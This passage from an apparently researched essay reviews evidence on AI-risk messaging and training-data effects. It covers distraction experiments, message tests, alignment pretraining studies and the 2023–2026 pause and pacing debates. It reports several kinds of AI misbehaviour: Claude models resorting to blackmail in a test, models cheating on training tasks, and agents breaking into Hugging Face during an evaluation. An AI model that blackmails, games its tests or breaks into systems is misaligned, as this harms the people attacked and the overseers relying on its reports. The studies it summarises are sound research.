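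An idea's history doesn't show whether it is true, and the estimate of 80 million expected deaths doesn't depend on longtermism. But the criticism is relevant to who gets funding and whose views are heard. If most of the funding comes from a few donors who share an outlook, researchers may stop questioning its assumptions.

Bareis and colleagues looked for such assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Hardly any discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Many gave precise probabilities with little support, and Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make their authors look like experts. They blame the gaps on a lack of work from the humanities, though several of the papers they discuss are by philosophers. They also left out blogs, books and commentaries, where they acknowledge much of this debate takes place, so their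 findings may not apply to the whole field.

The frame probably did not create the division, because the two groups already had different training, funders and ideas of what was urgent. The people behind the 2023 statement did not dismiss present harms either. In the press release, Hendrycks called misinformation and malicious use "immediate AI risks" and asked governments to deal with the risk of extinction as well. Critics could fairly answer that the sentence everyone signed mentioned only extinction.

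The two groups do compete for institutions. When Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned". Safety researchers lost much less, because work on biological weapons and cyberattacks continued. But the government made this choice while moving away from the word "safety", so the decision is weak evidence that extinction warnings pushed bias out.

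One paper in the review, by Bajgar and Horenovsky, suggests combining the two agendas by starting from negative human rights, such as the rights to life, to property and not to be tortured, and asking whether an AI system threatens them. The question applies equally to a self-driving car and a future superintelligence, so researchers could work together on tests or legal duties without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. To agree on how to divide a budget, though, they would still need some view of the probabilities.

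## What experiments show about existential messages

Critics say extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI does now, while many who issue the warnings hope they will get people to act. Researchers have tested both ideas, the first much more thoroughly than the second. They have also begun to study whether training AI systems on text about hostile AI makes them behave worse.

### Do the warnings distract people?

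*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords likewise said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Talk of extinction might distract individuals, who could worry less about biased software after reading about extinction, or institutions, which have limited time and money.

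In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant was randomly assigned to see five headlines about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short opening text. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be similar across topics.

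In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They then realised that this question might mix up the chance of a harm with its size, so in the second they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They used all three ratings in the third. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines.

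| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
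| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some low p-values by chance.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm were also increases, although only one was clearly more than chance. So if anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms.

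The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is consistent with distraction and has an adjusted p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the third experiment was larger and found a rise of 0.11. Given that rise's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

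Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public discussion of the two shouldn't be "either-or".

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. However, participants didn't have to choose between harms and could give both kinds a 9, whereas critics are often concerned about competition for something scarce, such as a legislator's time or a newspaper's front page. An editor may run a story about extinction instead of one about biased software, and the reader then never learns about the bias. Comparing people who saw existential headlines with people who saw none can't detect that kind of loss.

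### Legislators, funders and the press

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that existential messages distract individuals, but says they don't settle how agendas, funding and regulation are affected. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

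Events in 2023 are a partial test of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from other harms, because the subject was suddenly in the news that spring. President Biden's executive order in October still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy in the second half of the year. The Bletchley summit fits the claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects close to existential risk.

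*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that an international summit naturally takes up global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss. This reasonably explains the summit's agenda, but it doesn't show whether the ministers who attended spent less time on AI bias after they returned home.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the same group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to make a grant, so these decisions may have come too early to reflect a slow change of priorities.

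Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose after existential risk entered the news. After controlling for general interest in AI, searches about copyright tended to be lower when searches about existential risk were higher, but for most topics there was no clear relationship.

The press does not seem to have overemphasized extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks that news media reported in 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, into six groups. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental risks but behind risks to society, legal rights, thinking and the safety of online content.

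*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms "largely unsupported", even for policy. This doesn't refute the claim, because interest in AI was growing so fast that almost any related subject could gain attention, and work on present harms might have gained even more without the warnings. But people who make the claim should be able to point to a bill or grant that disappeared. The best example is probably the British institute's later decision to drop its work on bias, though that is weak evidence.

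Arvind Narayanan, who objects to basing policy on probabilities of extinction, has since said he was wrong to think that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. He thinks groups that campaign on present harms and groups that campaign on extinction have often helped each other, though they are reluctant to work together.

### A contest between 18 messages

A warning can fail to prompt action even if it doesn't reduce people's other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

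On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across all participants.

This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as best 20 times and as worst 35 times, it scores (20 − 35)/100 = −0.15. If people chose at random, they would pick it as best 25 times and as worst 25 times, and it would score zero.

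Jobs were the most persuasive topic, followed by children, and the three messages about children did about equally well. Messaging about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

A theme's average can depend heavily on one message. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real, and would have scored about zero without it. Only three messages covered extinction, and a better-written one might have done noticeably better.

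The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the paper, calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the full results, however, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The bigger limitation is that best-worst scores only compare messages with each other. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores average about zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all of them work. Suppose 10 people in 100 would sign a petition without any message, and four messages would raise that to 30, 28, 26 and 24. If everyone ranks the messages in that order, the last one scores −1, the lowest possible score, although it more than doubles the number of signatures. The scores would be the same if none of the four persuaded anyone but people still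 ranked them in that order.

Trippenbach and colleagues showed every group a message, so they couldn't test whether an extinction message persuades people. They didn't check whether anyone signed anything or contacted anyone. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. In the crime experiments by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence on their answers.

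The paper's own focus groups showed a hint of this problem. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own jobs, and often thought retraining was up to them. The winning theme may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to write to a politician.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. All three have support in other fields, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody had directly tested them on messages about AI.

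The first explanation doesn't fully fit the results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a weapon than an AI system that nobody can control. If so, campaigners worried about catastrophe might be more effective describing an AI-designed virus than talking about extinction in general.

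Nuclear weapons raise another problem for the theory. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is one of the paper's own examples of a film that mobilised the public. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear destruction wasn't abstract to viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and many of whom had lived through the Second World War. This is plausible, but it means extinction messages can work once people can connect them to something familiar.

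The paper's other evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" reached a small peak when the 2023 extinction statement came out, but the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after reports about a 16-year-old who had killed himself, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are volatile. Searches also reflect curiosity more than willingness to act, and it is hardly fair to compare one shocking news story with years of general warnings.

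Campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations ran the test, and their paper looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI. They aren't hostile to the extinction frame, since they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. This makes the low score for extinction more credible, although the ranking also supports the strategy they recommend.

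Campaigners who choose a message about children hope that anger about chatbots' effects on them will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help with catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. However, they concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Those limits would protect some children but do almost nothing about loss of control, so the message could win public support without achieving the campaigners' wider aim.

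The ranking may also be out of date. Most respondents to Politico's September 2026 poll saw extinction as a real possibility, so people might find an extinction message more believable now than they did in October 2025.

### Longer warnings

People in a best-worst test read each message in a few seconds. Other researchers have given people much more to read or listen to and measured their beliefs before and after.

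*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans to read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half got a version that said, for example, that nobody understands how models "think", while the other half read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Hou and colleagues analysed 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

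The human-like wording made little or no difference. The combined data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The experiment therefore gives little support, at least for effects within an hour, to critics' suspicion that existential messages work by making machines sound like scheming people.

Another 97 of the 815 participants read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and large-scale harm. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

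Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For societal impact, the data fit a change in opinion 147,324 times better than no change. This makes it almost certain that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure by how much. For safety testing, the factor was about 37, but the result is less secure than that suggests. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, always in the same order, so part of the shift could come from the questions.

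The data were inconclusive on whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI, even though this is the belief one would most expect it to change. This part of the experiment also had no comparison group, as Hou and colleagues only compared each reader's answers before and after reading it.

They had included the packet partly because of a May 2024 experiment on news framing, which did have a control group. In it, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's dangers, 829 read one on its benefits, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. Compared with the definition, the article on dangers lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

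These effects are fairly large for a single article, but the article was mostly about ordinary harms such as surveillance and students who no longer learn to write, so the results are weak evidence about extinction messages. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which they could not do for the control group. This may be why the article groups were so much smaller, and the people left in them were probably more attentive, on average, than the control group.

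A single sentence has much less effect. In another experiment, support for developing AI was 55% among people who read that it brought many dangers and could end humanity, and 58% among those who read no such sentence.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

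The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the survey offered only seven ranges to choose from, so the median moved just from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

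The people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One explanation is that the arguments were new to the first group and familiar to the others. The last row is weak evidence because it covers only ten experts, two of whom lowered their estimates.

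The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and around 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreement rose to 96% afterwards. There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Their survey suggests that a long, serious discussion can raise newcomers' estimates in a willing audience. It doesn't show how many people would sit through one, or whether any of the 89 had acted on their new beliefs a week later.

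These results don't necessarily conflict with the October 2025 ranking, because an extinction warning could be a poor slogan and still persuade people when argued for an hour. If so, someone who needs a million signatures would do better to talk about jobs or children, while someone trying to convince a few officials or scientists might reasonably talk about extinction. However, none of these experiments tested officials or scientists as a group.

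### Hostile AI in the training data

Extinction warnings also end up in AI training data. In pretraining, language models learn to predict text, much of it from the web. If that text mostly describes AI systems as deceptive and power-hungry, a model told to act as an AI assistant might predict deceptive behaviour and so produce it. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems, millions of them describing bad behavior for the third model and similar ones describing good behavior for the fourth. These additions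 made up about 1% of the training text.

They then gave each model 4,174 imaginary situations with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

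| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

According to the paper's subtitle, discussion of AI "causes" self-fulfilling misalignment or alignment, but the evidence for alignment is much stronger. Documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices by about 35 percentage points on both sets of questions, whereas documents about badly behaved AI added six points on one set and nothing on the other. Each question had two options, so random guessing would give 50% misaligned choices, and the model with the extra documents about badly behaved AI did no worse than that.

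Filtering had a larger effect, which suggests that something in ordinary discussion of AI makes models behave worse. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining text and removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we can't tell whether extinction warnings, science fiction or something else caused the harm.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models further training to be helpful and safe. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had learned from good examples. The model trained on extra hostile text ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps further training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent it clearly. However, when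 Tice and colleagues added hostile text only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment remained after the further training.

The good examples had an alignment tax of two to four percentage points in average performance on seven tests of ability. Some of that drop could be chance, because each model was trained only once. The models were also tiny by current standards, and they chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

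If these results hold for larger models, researchers have little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Many of the helpful documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so a document can discuss danger and still help. Developers can add good examples themselves, which is far more practical than asking everyone online to write optimistic stories about AI.

Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion from its own models, some of which resorted to blackmail in one of its tests. The company now thinks this came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that training on documents about its written principles for Claude, together with stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like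 this material. Training on situations close to the test reduced blackmail but did not help elsewhere.

Anthropic says every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test that revealed the blackmail (The Next Web, 2026). This is encouraging, but a successful remedy doesn't prove what caused the problem. The good stories might have worked just as well if the blackmail had come from another source, such as thrillers about human blackmailers.

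*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers of models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the researchers trained the models on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So what a model has read about a behaviour can affect what else it does. But the good examples used by Tice and colleagues did not help with a similar problem, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave broadly.

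*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the largest of these tests, used models with up to 110 billion parameters and added up to a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about alignment late in training. In simple settings, the documents could change a model's motivation. But when the researchers wanted a model to follow several rules, it reliably learned only the ones that its training had demonstrated. They were also the most cautious about the remedy, concluding that there isn't enough public evidence to say the method can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

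## Pause, pace and inevitability: the words for and against restraint

Someone who believes AI could kill everyone may still oppose slowing it down, because they think it can't be done. Two phrases common among people who worry about AI risk support this view. "Someone will build it anyway" implies that one company's restraint is pointless, and "there is no fire alarm" implies that no event will ever persuade everyone at once. People who want restraint have also had trouble naming it, and their preferred word changed from "pause" to "pace" between 2023 and 2026.

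### "Someone will build it anyway"

The inevitability argument is that if one company or country stops, somebody less careful will do the work instead. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replied that AI safety researchers were applying a double standard. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine, yet dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious because it meant coordinating a lot of people.

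Grace thinks technology is much less inevitable than it looks. Nobody builds machines that only harm their owners, and an AI system likely to kill its makers would be just as worthless to them, if they understood the danger. People have also held back technologies that were probably valuable:

- American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
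- Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then drew up guidelines that prohibited some experiments.
- Hardly anyone clones people or edits the genes of embryos, although countries never explicitly agreed to hold back together. A scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison.

Grace's list also includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Even when nobody is trying to slow a technology down, small obstacles can delay it for years. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume.

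She also doubts that restraint needs a world government. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they can see it is a bad idea, and stigma or similar laws in different places can hold back other activities without a treaty.

Even if a rival builds the system anyway, racing may be the wrong response. In one of Grace's models, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. The best choice is to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one for yourself. Grace says these models probably aren't very good, but they show that "they will build it" doesn't automatically imply "so we should build it faster".

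### Where the inevitability argument is strongest

Grace's historical list is less convincing than her models. She offers it as a set of guesses, and some countries went ahead with several of the technologies on it. France built dozens of nuclear reactors while other countries hesitated, and fracking transformed American gas production while some European governments banned it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which are also on the list.

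Human cloning is a better example, but a country that clones people gains little advantage over its rivals. AI could bring companies large profits and governments military power, so anyone who refused to pause could gain a lot. A pause may also delay AI less than it seems to, because chips would keep improving and developers might make up much of the lost time when they resume.

These objections show that one company probably can't prevent dangerous AI forever by abstaining, but not that delay is worthless. If the leading laboratory is six months ahead of the next one and stops, the dangerous system arrives six months later. Whether that matters depends on what people do with the time. Grace suspects that people treat any temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

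The value of a delay can also change. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes someone who used to think slowing down was as pointless as briefly delaying a roller coaster. This person thinks a year's pause in the days of GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents now speed up the best alignment researchers so much that an extra six months "might decide how this goes".

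Dario Amodei of Anthropic seems to have changed his mind in a similar way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi read Amodei's January 2026 essay as ruling out much restraint because others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He still believed that others would build AI, and warned that abstaining would place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objected to imagining AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He argued that if many companies can build AI, how they build it matters enormously.

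### "There is no fire alarm"

The fire-alarm meme comes from Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when they began to cough.

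Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when they hear it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Every sign would be open to dispute, like smoke, because people could always say that a task had turned out to be easier than it looked. Researchers had said this about chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Expert forecasts wouldn't help either. In a survey of 352 researchers, those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation put even odds on it happening within 121 years, while those asked about every task said 44 years. The first group had just answered questions about particular occupations,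 which may have pushed its answer later. He concluded that people who wait for a clear sign will wait until it is too late, so they should start work now.

At least one reader took the advice, commenting under the essay that they had been waiting for warning signs and would now stop waiting. This is only one comment, but most of the phrases in this debate have even less direct evidence of changing anyone's mind.

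Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but disputed almost every claim about the fire alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She suspects alarms work mainly because they wake people who are asleep or because someone in authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave.

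According to Grace, groups usually escalate their response to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, a third goes to look, and each makes it less embarrassing for the next to worry. Concern about recombinant DNA spread from a few scientists, and others opposed it until the end. For the ozone hole, a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences came closer to being an alarm and preceded national bans on the chemicals responsible, but the report existed only because some people were already worried.

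She also pointed out that people build fire alarms. A company could decide in advance which test result would make it stop, at a time when writing the rule doesn't make anyone look frightened.

### The summer of 2026 as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, an agreed sign that AGI is close, from a "warning shot", an AI system behaving dangerously. The break-in would be a warning shot. But Yudkowsky's argument is largely about when people feel able to show alarm, so the reactions to the break-in are still a fair test of it.

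On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control. In September Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors.

This contradicts one of Yudkowsky's more specific predictions, that the heads of major AI research groups would still be publishing articles against such worries when AGI was nearly complete. By September several were publishing or endorsing warnings instead. But the prediction is hard to refute, because he could reply that AGI isn't nearly complete, or that people have become alarmed only "very soon before the end", which his essay allows for.

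His narrower claim, that no sign will convince everybody, has held up well. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and one OpenAI employee who signed the letter reassured his "accelerationist followers" that he was still on their side.

Some of the alarm also came from state lawmakers who, as the title of their statement suggests, were already sponsoring AI safety laws. In early September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the summer's reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot to us all".

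Overall, events fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Like the 2023 extinction statement, the July letter served partly as an alarm by showing worried people that they weren't alone. But Grace admitted that gradual escalation might be too slow for AI, and a few months of agreement between company heads don't show whether it is.

### The pause letter and its polls

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was much more specific than most later calls for restraint. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. No leading laboratory announced such a pause.

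Most Americans supported a pause in polls from April 2023. The polling company YouGov found 58 to 61% support for a six-month pause, depending on how it worded the question, with 19 to 23% opposed. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found 51% support and 25% opposition.

Rethink Priorities asked a somewhat more neutral question than YouGov, and 20% of its respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a pause. Among people who took a side, support was about 67% in its poll and between 72% and 76% in YouGov's, so the neutral answers explain only part of the gap. The two organisations also recruited and weighted their samples differently. Given these differences, the gap is not good evidence that support fell or that one of the polls was wrong.

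Politico's 2026 poll, in which 48% chose slowing down, isn't comparable with either, because its question mentioned that America might fall behind. Nobody seems to have tested "pause", "slow down" and "pace" against each other on the same sample.

### From "pause" to "pace"

By 2026 some campaigners had turned to calling for slower AI development rather than a halt. On 9 July, before the Hugging Face attack, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of the plan's authors as wanting development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

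In their letter, published nineteen days later, the employees asked for less. They wanted the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given place build systems above a specified level of capability, which could mean a month's delay or a permanent ban.

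This vagueness helped people sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. One colleague signed despite opposing any stop, and another, Micah Carroll, thought an indefinite ban might become urgent.

Nate Soares, who wants AI development to stop, thought the letter was too soft. He objected to the words "to realize AI's potential" because they imply that AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. He also noticed that signatories and readers could understand "emerging risks" differently, as either today's hacking incidents or machines that replace humanity. thezvi, who supports the letter, agrees that this phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thinks that was the right choice.

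About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter, according to a count quoted by thezvi that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many signatories were senior, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

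News coverage lost the distinction between pacing and slowing almost immediately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause. But CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The careful wording probably did more to attract signatures than to inform the public.

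### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei's September essay asked for an actual slowdown, though not a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic would do this whatever the others did.
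2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it for alignment. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it couldn't pull ahead during a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The newspaper would probably have been hostile anyway, but the accusation is easy to make against a plan that asks for China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips.

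Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a different policy from slowing research, because an unreleased model can still escape from a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

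Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

### Brakes and guardrails

Both sides also used driving metaphors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories as agreeing that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". The employees used this premise of the inevitability argument to ask for joint action, while others use it to justify racing.

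Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

A brake slows a car, while a guardrail keeps it on the road at whatever speed the driver chooses, so a politician could reject brakes and still require companies to test their models or report incidents. Trump's remark leaves no role for guardrails, because a president's judgement isn't a rule that a company can follow or an inspector can check.

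### What each word commits its speaker to

The table compares the main proposals. For contrast, it also includes the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which had gathered more than 50,000 signatures according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

| Proposal | Who holds back | What they hold back | For how long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause" (2023 letter) | All laboratories | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Not named, but the pause must be verifiable |
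| "Prohibition" (2025 statement) | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not named |
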